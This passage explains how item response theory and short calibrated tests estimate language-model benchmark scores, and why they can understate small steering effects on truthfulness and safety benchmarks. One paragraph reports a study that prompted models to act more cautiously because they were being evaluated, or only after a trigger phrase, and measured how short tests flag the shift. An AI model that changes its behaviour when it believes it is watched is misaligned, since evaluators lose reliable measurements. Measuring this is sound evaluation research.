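2. A clustering algorithm sorts the items into 100 groups with similar numbers. From each group they keep the item nearest the centre, called the anchor, and give it a weight equal to the group's share of the benchmark.
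3. The new model answers the 100 anchors. Adding up the weights of the anchors it passes gives a first estimate of its full score.
4. Holding the item parameters fixed, they find the ability (or abilities) that would make these 100 answers most likely.

The ability then gives a probability of passing each item that the model did not answer. The p-IRT estimate, short for "performance-IRT", puts these predictions in place of the missing answers:

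p-IRT = (passes on asked items + sum of predicted probabilities on unasked items) / N

N is the number of items in the benchmark, which is 817 for TruthfulQA. If a model passes 60 of 100 anchors, and its predicted probabilities of passing the other 717 items average 58%, the p-IRT estimate is (60 + 416) / 817, or 58%, with most of it coming from the predictions.

The final estimate, gp-IRT (the g is for "generalized"), is a mixture:

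gp-IRT = λ × weighted anchor score + (1 − λ) × p-IRT

The weighted anchor score is noisy because it depends on only 100 answers, but it is roughly unbiased, and the noise shrinks with more anchors. The p-IRT estimate is less noisy, especially if the ability estimate uses answers from several benchmarks, but its predictions will be biased if the fitted curves poorly describe the model being evaluated. Extra anchors make the ability estimate more precise but do not correct the curves, so the bias remains.

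The best mixture depends on V, the variance of the anchor score, and B, the bias of p-IRT:

λ = B² / (V + B²)

Maia Polo and colleagues approximate V by dividing the average variance of a single answer by the number of anchors, then by four, because they assume that well-chosen anchors halve the standard error. They approximate B by fitting the IRT model to one group of calibration models and measuring the error in its predicted scores for another group. With a pass rate of 60% and 100 anchors, V is 0.24 / 400, or 0.0006. If the predictions are typically off by two points, B² is 0.0004 and λ is 0.4, so the anchor score gets 40% of the weight. A typical error of five points would raise this to 81%. With 400 anchors and a two-point error, it would be 73%.

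These weights suit ordinary models. The formula uses the same λ for every new model, so the predictions still get 60% of the weight even if steering makes them less accurate.

### How predicted answers can shrink a steering effect

In the running example, steering raised the score on a hundred TruthfulQA items from 60 to 65. Suppose the full score also rises by exactly five points. Suppose also that half of all items are sharp (a = 2) and half are blunt (a = 0.5), and that the hundred anchors have the same mix and equal weights. Assume the unsteered model has a 60% chance of passing each item, and steering raises this to 70% on the blunt items but doesn't change it on the sharp ones. The steered model then still passes 30 of the 50 sharp anchors, but passes 35 of the 50 blunt ones instead of 30.

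The 2PL model estimates ability from the number of passes, weighted by each item's discrimination. Five extra passes on blunt items add 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 weighted passes, whereas five on sharp items would have added 10. Dividing the added weighted passes by the test's total information gives the approximate change in ability. Each sharp item contributes 4 × 0.24 = 0.96 to that total and each blunt item contributes 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.06, which adds up to 51 over the whole test. The five extra passes on blunt items therefore raise the estimated ability by about 2.5 / 51 = 0.049.

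This small rise increases the predicted scores on the unasked items by about 2.4 points for sharp items, where steering had no effect, and by 0.6 points for blunt items, where steering added ten points. The average predicted gain is 1.5 points.

| Quantity | Gain from steering (points) |
|---|---|
| True full score | 5.0 |
| Raw anchor score | 5.0 |
| Predicted answers on the 717 unasked items | 1.5 |
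| p-IRT | 1.9 |
| gp-IRT with λ = 0.4 | 3.1 |

The estimate misses almost two of the five points, and a larger sample of anchors with the same mix would not correct the predictions. This is because the 2PL treats every improvement as a gain in ability, which should help most on sharp items near the model's level. Steering for honesty might well work differently, since it may target blunt items, on which generally stronger models do little better.

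The estimated gain can also be too high. If steering helped only on the sharp items, and again raised the full score by five points, gp-IRT would estimate a gain of about 5.5. A reader who sees only the final estimate can't tell which case applies.

Estimating ability from several benchmarks makes p-IRT steadier for ordinary models, but it makes the problem worse when steering affects only one benchmark, because unchanged scores on the others can hide the effect. If a single ability were fitted to this test and five others, each equally informative and with unchanged scores, the ability estimate would barely move. The predicted gain on the unasked TruthfulQA items would then fall from 1.5 points to about 0.25. Fitting several abilities would help if one of them happened to track truthfulness.

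The same arithmetic applies to losses. If steering damaged the blunt items of a capability benchmark by the same amount, gp-IRT would estimate a three-point loss instead of five. In a capability check, this shrinkage makes it easier to conclude that the intervention did no harm.

A second kind of shrinkage comes from the way many teams estimate ability. If a model passes every item, its most likely ability is infinite. *Assessing individual-level change in dementia research* describes this problem in tests of human memory, along with the usual Bayesian remedy, which combines the answers with a prior distribution of abilities in the population. A prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 acts roughly like one extra unit of information at the average. This hardly matters on a test with 51 units, but on a test with four it moves the estimate about a fifth of the way towards the average and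 shrinks the difference between two versions of a model by about a fifth.

The prior matters most near the ceiling, where many safety scores lie. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of the 77 models in Spagliardi and colleagues' study responded safely to more than 95% of the 1,000 items, yet the estimated abilities of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A model's exact position at the top of the scale depends on very few answers, since a score of 99.9% means a single unsafe response. Spagliardi and colleagues nevertheless present the spread as finer resolution among the safest models.

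### Fixed tests chosen for their information

Kipnis and colleagues built metabench from six benchmarks containing 28,632 items. They first discarded items that more than 95% of the calibration models passed and items where success was unrelated to the total score. For each benchmark, they then tried 10,000 random subsets of each size they considered and kept 350 items that predicted the full score well. After fitting IRT models to these items, they divided the range of abilities into intervals and took the most informative item in each, so that the test would work for both weak and strong models. The final version has 858 items, including 154 from TruthfulQA and 96 from MMLU.

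A flexible regression, fitted to the calibration models, estimates the full score from a model's ability and its raw score on the short test, rather than by adding up predicted answers. A more accurate version predicts each full score from the results on all six short tests, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. A steering vector that changes truthfulness but not mathematics breaks that pattern, so the regression would treat part of the change as chance.

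A badly chosen vector might cause a model to fail easy questions that almost every other model passes, and a capability check that discards those questions could miss the failures.

Spagliardi and colleagues compare several ways of choosing a fixed safety test. The simplest takes the items with the most total information across the calibration models, which favours the abilities where most of those models cluster. Another builds the test one item at a time, always adding the item that most reduces the sum of the models' standard errors. This spreads the items out, because another item reduces the standard error less for a model that the test already measures well. A further variant takes items in turn from four bands of difficulty. However, in the data Mandujano Reyes analysed, choosing items by their information did not reliably beat choosing them at random.

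### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test can choose different items for models of different ability, which a fixed test cannot do. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate 2PL to each of six benchmarks, using 102 calibration models. Every new model starts with the same item. The procedure then repeatedly picks the item with the highest Fisher information at the current ability estimate, so the next item is usually easier after a wrong answer and harder after a correct one.

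The test can end after a fixed number of items or once the standard error of the ability estimate is small enough. Hofmann and colleagues tried the second rule on checkpoints from one model's training, stopping when the standard error fell below the typical gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The test needed around 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

Choosing items for high discrimination also tends to avoid questions with a wrong official answer, since strong models often fail them. Among MMLU questions that human reviewers had checked, a test of 100 randomly chosen items contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive test.

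Because different models answer different items, evaluators compare them by estimated ability. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) calculate the probability that one model is better than another from the difference between their estimated abilities, divided by √(SE₁² + SE₂²), where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two estimates. If they cannot rank one model above the other with the required confidence before the budget runs out, they can report a tie.

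This formula assumes the two errors are independent, so for a steered model and its original, it does not account for the benefit of asking both versions the same questions. If each ability estimate has a standard error of 0.2, the difference has a standard error of 0.28, and the estimates must differ by about 0.55 to be significant at the 5% level. In the worked example above, the estimated ability changed by 0.049.

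Balkır and colleagues also extend adaptive testing to scores between 0 and 1, such as ratings from a language model judge. They keep the logistic curve for the expected score, μ, and replace the pass-or-fail outcome with a normal distribution whose variance is k × μ(1 − μ). The constant k, which they estimate from the calibration data, describes how noisy the scores are compared with pass-or-fail answers. Maia Polo and colleagues instead convert such scores to passes and fails, using a cutoff that makes the overall pass rate match the average score. This is simpler, but it can hide partial improvements. If the cutoff is 0.7 and steering raises many answers from 0.5 to 0.6, those answers still count as fails.

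### Error bars for IRT estimates

The binomial standard error, √(p(1 − p) / n), assumes that items were sampled at random and weighted equally. In an anchor test, an algorithm picks the items and weights them unequally. If one anchor represents 40 of TruthfulQA's 817 items, its weight is 4.9%, so changing that one answer moves the weighted score by almost as much as the whole steering effect. The error may still be smaller than the binomial formula gives, because good anchors represent their groups better than random items would. But it depends on how well the groups fit the new model, which can't be determined from p and n.

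An adaptive test keeps selecting items that the model has about an even chance of passing, so both weak and strong models pass close to half of them. The binomial formula therefore gives an interval around 50% regardless of the model's full score, and can't be used to measure the uncertainty in that score.

In IRT, the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, which is 1 / √51, or 0.14, in the worked example. Near this ability level, the average predicted pass rate rises by about 30 points per unit of ability, so the error corresponds to 4.2 points. Answers to the 717 unasked items would also vary around their predicted probabilities, which adds an error of 1.8 points to their average. Combining the two errors, and allowing for the 100 known answers, gives p-IRT a standard error of about 4.0 points for the full score. This is a modest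 improvement on the 4.6 points for a random sample of 100 items. It is also far from zero, although the formula for λ assumes that p-IRT has no variance. That assumption is reasonable only when ability is estimated from many more answers.

This calculation also treats the item parameters as exact, although they are estimated from a limited number of calibration models. Carrying their uncertainty through to the final score takes a lot of computation, and *Regularized Bayesian calibration and scoring of the WD-FAB IRT model* describes ignoring this uncertainty as common practice. The resulting standard errors are too small. *Accounting for item calibration error in computerized adaptive testing* warns that an adaptive test that stops at a target precision may therefore stop too early.

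Selecting items by their estimated discrimination adds to the problem, because the highest estimates are often partly due to luck. Suppose all 1,000 items in a benchmark have a true discrimination of 1, and calibration estimates each one with a standard error of 0.3. The 100 items with the highest estimates will average about 1.5. Since information depends on the square of discrimination, the test will appear to have 2.3 times its true information, and the score's calculated standard error will be about a third too small. *Item usage in a multidimensional computerized adaptive test (MCAT)*, a study of health questionnaires, notes that the danger grows as the test uses a smaller share of the available items. A 100-item version of MMLU uses less than 1% of the benchmark's items.

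Mandujano Reyes accounts for some of this uncertainty by treating both difficulty and ability as uncertain. Discrimination stays fixed because letting it vary together with difficulty produced poorly calibrated probabilities. Among the 12 models, only 2 of the 66 pairs differed with at least 95% confidence. That is surprisingly few for a test with tens of thousands of items, and the approximation used for the intervals may have made them wider.

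Kipnis and colleagues set the interval more empirically, using metabench's prediction errors on held-out models with similar predicted scores. This accounts for errors in the item parameters and in the shape of the curves, at least for models that resemble the calibration models. But it gives the error in one model's score, while a steering claim depends on the error in the difference between two versions of a model. To measure that in the same way, researchers would need full-benchmark results for many pairs of steered and unsteered models.

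## How closely short tests reproduce full benchmarks

To check a short test, researchers leave some models out of the calibration, estimate those models' scores from the selected items alone, and compare the estimates with their scores on the full benchmark. The error reflects both the choice of items and the statistical model. To judge it, a reader needs to know how large the error would have been with a random sample of the same number of items.

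### An average error of two points on MMLU

The best-known results come from Maia Polo and colleagues, who collected the answers of 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking based on six benchmarks including MMLU and TruthfulQA. They used three-quarters of the models for calibration and the rest for testing. With 100 anchor items from MMLU, the gp-IRT estimate differed from the full score by about 2 points on average. Across 99 randomly chosen test models, the error was at most 4 points for all but one, which had an extremely low score. The average error was also about 2 points when the test models were the newest on the leaderboard.

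With 100 random items and a pass rate of 60%, the standard error is 4.9 points, or an average error of 3.9 points. Selecting the items instead roughly halves the average error, to about 2 points. By the standard error formula, random sampling needs about 400 items to reach 2 points, and Maia Polo and colleagues found it took more than 400 in practice. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 open-ended instructions, random sampling needed only 200 items to match 100 selected ones.

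These figures may be slightly optimistic for the released version. The researchers repeated the selection five times with different random seeds and released the set of 100 MMLU items that did best on the test models. Some of that set's advantage is probably luck, though the effect should be small with so many test models.

### The error in a difference

If the errors follow a normal curve, an average error of 2 points means a standard error of about 2.5. For two models with independent errors, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 × √2, or 3.5 points, and the 95% interval extends 7 points either way. In the steering example, a random sample of 100 items gave an interval of 7.5 points either way when the two versions were compared item by item. On these assumptions, selecting the items is only slightly more precise than sampling them at random when the goal is to compare two models.

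Assuming independent errors is probably too pessimistic, because both versions answer the same anchors, so part of the error cancels. But the errors would need a correlation of about 0.75 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point effect.

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, provide some evidence on how much cancels. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter language models that differed only in the random seed for their initial values, then scored them on three full benchmarks and on the 100-item versions that Maia Polo and colleagues had released. The table gives the standard deviation of the ten scores, in points, averaged over 21 checkpoints.

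| Benchmark | All items | 100 anchors, weighted score | 100 anchors, gp-IRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.86 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.41 | 1.16 | 1.49 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 0.21 | 2.06 | 2.42 |

The standard deviations in the table exclude any error that all ten models share. On ARC-Challenge, for example, the weighted anchor score was 6.5 points too high on average at the end of training, but this would not affect a comparison between two of the models. On HellaSwag, a standard deviation of 2.42 means that two nearly identical models could easily differ by up to 6.7 points on the short test, compared with 0.6 points on the full benchmark. The 6.7-point figure is close to the 7 points calculated for independent errors.

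A steered model probably agrees with its original on more items than two separately trained models do, so a steering study may have less noise, but so would a random sample. If two of the ten models disagreed on 10% of items, 100 random items would give an interval of plus or minus 6.2 points. The gp-IRT estimates were closer than the weighted scores to the true averages on all three benchmarks but varied more between runs. Madaan and colleagues conclude that such subsets are promising for estimating a model's score but urge caution in using them to compare models.

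### Tests of 25 items for safety

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran a similar check on eight safety benchmarks with up to 192 models. They first looked at which benchmarks rank models similarly and found three groups. The first, which they call refusal strictness, includes HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. Models that do well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tend to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard. The second, truthfulness, consists of TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, a benchmark of harmful questions. The third, contextual harm, consists of AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

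Each group had a fixed test of 25 items, which was calibrated on 75% of the models and evaluated on the other 25%. This was repeated for 20 random splits. A regression fitted to the calibration models converted each result into an estimate of the full score. Random sets of 25 items went through the same regression, so the comparison isolates the effect of choosing the items.

The paper gives errors such as 0.047 without a unit. Its results section describes them as errors in ability, but its methods section defines them as errors in the full score, which runs from 0 to 1, so 0.047 means 4.7 percentage points. The arithmetic supports the methods section's definition. Estimating ability with a standard error of 0.047 takes about 450 units of information, or 18 per item, and a 2PL item can provide that much only if its discrimination is above 8.

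The errors are root-mean-square errors (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight. For normally distributed errors, RMSE is about 1.25 times the average absolute error.

| Group | RMSE, selected items (points) | RMSE, random items (points) | Rank correlation, selected | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 4.7 | 6.2 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
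| Truthfulness | 4.1 | 4.8 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 6.5 | 6.7 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Selecting items clearly helps with refusal strictness but hardly helps with contextual harm. For TruthfulQA alone, the truthfulness test had an RMSE of 5.2 points, compared with 6.5 for random items. An error of 5.2 points is larger than the five-point gain in the steering example, even before counting the error in the unsteered model's score.

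### A low error can mean that the models are alike

By the binomial formula, the pass rate on 25 random items has a standard error of 9.8 points when the true rate is 60%. The random tests in the table had much smaller errors, partly because the regression pulls estimates towards scores typical of the calibration models. If most models score between 55% and 65%, an estimate near 60% will rarely be far off, regardless of how the new model answers.

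The extreme case is to ignore the answers and guess the average score of the calibration models every time. The RMSE of this guess is roughly the standard deviation of the models' full scores. A rough value for the standard deviation follows from the table, since for a well-calibrated linear prediction

RMSE = standard deviation × √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between estimated and true scores. Using the rank correlations for r, the full scores have a standard deviation of about 14 points for refusal strictness and contextual harm, but only about 7 for truthfulness. The truthfulness test therefore has the lowest error of the three partly because the models differ so little. It improves on guessing the average by about 3 points, whereas the refusal test improves on it by about 9.

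The same regression can hide a steering effect. On average, a calibrated prediction retains a fraction r² of the true differences between models. For TruthfulQA, the rank correlation for selected items was 0.73, so the fraction is about 0.53. If a steering vector raised the full score by five points, and the gain resembled ordinary differences between models, the estimate would rise by only about 2.7 points. This shrinkage is sensible for a leaderboard, because a surprisingly high score on 25 items is usually partly luck.

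Developers of short tests could make the errors they report much easier to interpret by also reporting the error from guessing the average score. Readers could then see how much the new model's own answers contributed to the estimate's accuracy.

### How quickly random items catch up

Careful selection usually helps when a test has very few items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ten adaptively chosen items estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. At 25 items, the advantage narrowed to between 4% and 21%. At 50 items, random sampling matched or beat adaptive testing on five of the eight benchmarks tested.

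Results were better for a combined score across all eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing had a lower error than random sampling at every test length, though the two converged above 100 items. At 25 items, its error was 22% lower, and random sampling needed about 55 items to match it. The fixed test had a lower error than random sampling for tests of 10 to 50 items and a higher error for longer ones.

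Random sampling catches up partly because a benchmark has a limited number of highly discriminating items. Spagliardi and colleagues give this explanation for AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark of 5,694 prompts covering 314 risk categories, where random sampling did about as well as the other methods at around 50 items. Selection methods use the most discriminating items first and must then add less discriminating ones, while a larger random sample includes more of the best items by chance.

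Selecting the most discriminating items also favors those whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, fitted the 2PL to each, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. With priors that discouraged extreme estimates, the figures rose to 68% and 76%.

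Spagliardi and colleagues compared selection methods on six safety benchmarks, measuring only how well each reproduced the ranking of ten held-out models. The table shows the results at the test length where the adaptive method first reached a rank correlation of 0.90. The adaptive method never reached 0.90 on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice safety questions, so that row shows the longest test they tried.

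| Benchmark | Items in full | Items in short test | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

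On HarmBench, random selection did slightly better than adaptive selection. On SafetyBench it did far better, reaching 0.90 with about 556 items, although the adaptive method was ahead on very short tests (0.71 against 0.46 with 19 items). A likely cause is the small number of calibration models. The study had SafetyBench results for only 29 models and held out ten, which left 19 pass-or-fail answers per item to estimate its difficulty and discrimination. But the adaptive method kept a small lead on WMDP, where the study had equally few models.

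Spagliardi and colleagues suggest using the variation in discrimination between items to predict whether careful selection will help on a benchmark, since there is little to gain if all items are equally informative. The rule fits AIR-Bench, but they note two exceptions. Selection helped on SimpleSafetyTests even though its items are fairly uniform, and it did not help on HarmBench, where items vary more. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did find a benefit on HarmBench, using more models and a different measure of success, so whether selection helps may depend on the study as much as on the benchmark.

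The standard-error formula can also be used to check published results for random sampling. In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) choose items by the mental skills they require, as rated by GPT-4o, so that no calibration models are needed. With 143 items from the whole Open LLM Leaderboard, they report an average error of 2.9 points, 63% lower than for random selection. This implies an error of nearly 8 points for random selection, but the formula gives at most 3.3 for 143 items. In another of their experiments, random selection still had an error of about 8 points with 2% of the leaderboard, or some 570 items, but the formula gives less than 2 for that many.

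A constant error of this kind suggests a mismatch between the sample and the target. The mismatch may arise because the leaderboard's average counts six benchmarks equally, while MMLU and HellaSwag supply 84% of the items. Whatever the cause, the 63% improvement is weak evidence of the benefit of selection. The same experiment gives some reason to doubt gp-IRT, whose error rose from 3.9 to 6.3 points as the test grew from 0.5% to 10% of the items. Bean and colleagues suspect overfitting. But gp-IRT had errors below 2 points in their tests across different model architectures, so the problem may be specific to one setup.

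### What a high rank correlation can hide

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of the models on the short test with their order on the full benchmark. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For n models without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose a short test puts every one of ten models in the wrong place by swapping first with second, third with fourth, and so on. Each d is then 1 or −1, the squares add up to 10, and ρ is 1 − 60/990, or 0.94. A test that gets all five of these neighbouring pairs wrong would still pass the 0.90 threshold comfortably. A steered model and its original would usually be neighbours.

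The correlation is also unaffected by changes too small to alter the order. If ten models have full scores of 30%, 36%, 42% and so on up to 84%, steering could lower any one of them by three points without changing the ranking. A short test that missed this loss completely would keep a perfect correlation.

How high the correlation gets depends heavily on which models are in the study. If measurement errors are independent, the expected correlation between short-test and full scores is roughly

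s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of the models' full scores and e is the standard error of the short test. When scores are spread evenly from 30% to 75%, s is 13 points, and 100 random items with a standard error of 4.9 points give a correlation of 0.94. For a group of similar models with a standard deviation of 3 points, the same test gives 0.52. The 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard resemble the first group, because Maia Polo and colleagues deliberately chose models at regular intervals along the ranking.

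Madaan and colleagues measured how often a short test reverses a comparison between two models. They checked every pair among 70 models to see whether the 100-item gp-IRT estimate and the full benchmark disagreed about which was better. They then repeated the check for the 14 best models.

| Benchmark | Pairs reversed, all 70 models | Pairs reversed, 14 best models |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 10% | 5% |
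| GSM8K | 5% | 11% |
| HellaSwag | 10% | 31% |

The 31% on HellaSwag means that 28 of 91 pairs were reversed, while random guessing would reverse about 45. On ARC-Challenge, the best models were easier to order than the whole group, so strong models are not always hard to order, and weaker models can be hard to order too. The difficulty depends on how close together the scores are.

On AIR-Bench, Spagliardi and colleagues reached a rank correlation of 0.91 with six adaptively chosen items and report a saving of 99.9%. Six items may be enough to sort a varied group of models from cautious to permissive. But if a team gave the same six items to a steered model and the original model, the difference would be statistically significant only if one passed all six and the other failed all six.

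How closely a short test reproduces the full result also depends on the score being reproduced. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first calculated a combined safety score by averaging the eight benchmarks, although OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering where others reward refusing. With 25 random items, the rank correlation was 0.65. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard's scores before averaging raised it to 0.82, a larger gain than any selection method had achieved. But the reversal made the combined score easier to reproduce by rewarding models for refusing harmless requests.

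### Searching for the best subset

A more direct way to build a short test is to search for the items that best predict full scores, without a theory of ability and difficulty. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* with a method called EssenceBench. It first discards items that closely resemble others in wording or in which models pass them. A genetic algorithm then starts with random subsets, measures how well each one predicts the full scores, and repeatedly combines and alters the best ones. The method also estimates how much each item contributes and uses these estimates to guide further searches.

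The results on Open LLM Leaderboard data are better than those of earlier methods, especially for longer tests. These are the RMSEs in points:

| Benchmark and test length | Random items | metabench method | EssenceBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 100 items | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| MMLU, 500 items | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K, 100 items | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag, 50 items | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| HellaSwag, 500 items | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

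As in the safety study, the errors for random items are far below what the binomial formula predicts, partly because a regression converts every short-test result into a full score. Wang and colleagues also kept the subset with the lowest error for each method, so the "random" column shows a better-than-typical draw. Even against this strong baseline, the search cut the error by about 20% with 100 MMLU items and by about half with 500.

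If the 0.6-point error on MMLU also held for modified models, with independent errors, a 500-item test could detect a difference of about 2.4 points with 80% power. For capability checks, that would be a substantial improvement over 500 random items, for which the paired formula gives 4.8 points when 15% of items are discordant. But the evidence comes from models drawn from every tenth of the leaderboard's score range, and many of these are modified versions of one another. The calibration data may therefore include close relatives of most test models. Searching thousands of subsets can also produce one that fits patterns peculiar to those model families.

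The best-known claim in *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, as stated in the version published at ICLR (2026), is that using only 50 of HellaSwag's roughly 10,000 items shifts 95% of models by at most 5% in rank. The shift is a percentage of the number of models, so in a ranking of 1,000, a model could move 50 places in either direction and still count as preserved. The abstract of the 2025 version also says 5%, but its results section gives the limit for a similar test as 10%, or 100 places. Either limit may be acceptable for an overview of a large leaderboard, but both are too loose to show whether a model moved slightly up or down after steering.

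### Ranking and monitoring as intended uses

The developers of these tests could fairly object that they did not design them to establish small differences. In their 2026 abstract, Wang and colleagues describe their aim as keeping "the collective ordering of many models stable". Maia Polo and colleagues and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues both intend their tests for frequent use during development. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues add that a short test only reproduces its benchmark, which may itself be a poor guide to safety in use.

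Short tests are useful for finding large changes. If the standard error of the difference between two scores is 3.5 points, a short test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about ten points. A team that runs such a test on every checkpoint could catch a serious loss of safety training within hours, whereas a full evaluation at the end might come too late to identify the cause. A false alarm does little harm if the team responds by running the full benchmark.

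Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave models a system prompt (standing instructions that precede a conversation) telling them they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. This shifted the estimated ability on HarmBench by a median of 1.69 units, and a 40-item test flagged 84% of these runs by comparing the new estimate with an earlier one. When the instruction applied only to one category of harm, or only after a trigger phrase, the estimate moved by 0.24 to 0.35 units. In the worked example of a five-point steering gain on blunt items, the estimated ability moved by 0.049 units.

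In one analysis of 134 models, 40-item tests could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs on at least one of eight benchmarks. That rate is high, but most of the pairs were unrelated models, and each pair had eight chances to differ. Of the 41 pairs that the tests could not separate, 24 were different versions or sizes of a model from the same developer, the study's closest equivalent to a model before and after an intervention. The models in the 41 pairs still gave different results on a median of 1,052 items, about a fifth of the total.

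Short tests are less reliable for monitoring training when the expected change between checkpoints is small. Madaan and colleagues measured how steadily scores rose over training, using a rank correlation that equals 1 if every checkpoint scores higher than the one before. The correlation fell from 0.99 with all items to 0.80 with the 100-item gp-IRT estimate on HellaSwag, and from 0.74 to 0.30 on GSM8K. A developer using the short version of GSM8K would see many drops in score that the full benchmark does not show.

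These results mostly concern separate models rather than changes to one model, so they give weaker support for comparing training interventions, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also list as a use. Spagliardi and colleagues themselves recommend running the full benchmark for a single evaluation or a benchmark with few items, because calibration may use more resources than it saves and the full test avoids the assumptions of a statistical model.

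## When the calibration does not fit the model being tested

A calibrated short test depends on having enough good calibration data to estimate each item's difficulty and discrimination, and on the new model passing and failing items in roughly the same pattern as the calibration models. A plain random sample depends on neither condition. The second condition is especially worrying in alignment research, because steering and fine-tuning are meant to make a model behave differently from earlier models.

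### Too few calibration models

Human exams typically have far more test takers than questions, while AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and perhaps a hundred models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, used simulations to find out how much this matters. They simulated answers under three IRT models, using item parameters and ability distributions drawn from six benchmarks, and checked how well four estimation methods recovered the true values. Across 18,000 conditions, the classical methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. The faster methods could handle the size, but they gave unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. The abilities of real models often aren't, because they form clusters.

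In *Model or Scaffold?*, a study of coding agents, Bulut (2026) cites Jiang and colleagues' finding that 30 test takers are too few to recover item parameters well. Spagliardi and colleagues had 29 models for two of their six safety benchmarks and at most 82 for the others.

Jiang and colleagues recommend a check that any team can run. The team generates artificial answers from the fitted model, fits the model again to those answers, and sees whether this recovers the original parameters. Bulut did this with simulated leaderboards of roughly 27 to 54 runs, and the recovered difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. That is reassuring, but Bulut's model gives every item the same discrimination, so it has far fewer parameters to estimate than the 2PL. The check also assumes that the fitted curves have the right shape, since the artificial answers are generated from them.

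With enough models, difficulty estimates become very stable. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) split 1,000 models into two random groups of 500, and the difficulty estimates from the two groups correlated at 0.992. However, only 869 of the 1,000 models were distinct, and they came from 50 combinations of model family and size. Models in one group were closely related to models in the other, so the agreement is weak evidence that the estimates would fit a model from outside those families.

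Calibration gets harder when models have answered different questions. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, describe a public store of evaluation results in which only 15% of possible model-benchmark combinations have any data, and 59% of model pairs share no benchmark. They also tested IRT on 18 tasks from the HELM suite, using only eight answers per model on each task. IRT's mean error against the full scores was 34 points, compared with 9 for a simple average of the eight answers. With one question per task, the IRT error was 35 points, so seven more answers per model barely helped, probably because few models had answered any given question. On a second collection of 16 tasks, IRT did better than the simple average with one question per task (16 points against 22) but worse with eight (14 against 8).

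### Why the most discriminating items are partly lucky

The highest discrimination estimates are often partly due to luck, especially when there are few calibration models. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items and a team has 100 calibration models, half of them strong and half weak. On every item, strong models have a 60% chance of passing and weak models a 40% chance, so all items discriminate equally well. With 50 models on each side, the observed gap between the two pass rates has a standard error of about 10 points. The 25 items with the largest gaps will show an average gap of about 43 points. Among new models, the average gap on these items will be 20 points, or 47% of the gap seen in calibration. With 20 calibration models instead of 100, the top 25 items would show an average gap of about 71 points, and only 28% of it would remain among new models.

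Real fits can do worse than this even with more models, because a 2PL discrimination has no upper limit. If every model above some ability happens to pass an item and every model below it fails, the best-fitting curve is a vertical step and the discrimination estimate grows without bound. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used priors to limit this problem. In the split-half check on AdvBench, the top 25 items kept 68% of their discrimination with the priors, compared with 28% without them.

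These percentages understate the loss, because an item's information depends on the square of its discrimination. An item that keeps 28% of its discrimination supplies about 8% of the expected information at its own difficulty. A test made of such items would have a true standard error about 3.6 times the calculated one, or about 1.5 times if the items kept 68%.

Noisy answers in the calibration data make the selection depend even more on chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recorded one answer per model and item. When they collected answers again from the same model services, the results differed from the earlier ones on a median of 2.8% of items on Do-Not-Answer and 25% on TruthfulQA, where an answer passes if an automatic similarity score crosses a threshold.

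If chance reverses each recorded result with the same probability, 25% disagreement corresponds to a reversal rate of about 15%. In the example with 100 models, that would shrink the true gap from 20 points to 14. Luck would still add about 23 points to the top 25 items, so they would keep 38% of their apparent sharpness instead of 47%. Asking each calibration model the same question several times would reduce this noise, but it wouldn't make up for having too few models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) develops a version of the 2PL for repeated answers and probabilities, and tests it in simulations with five repeats per model and item.

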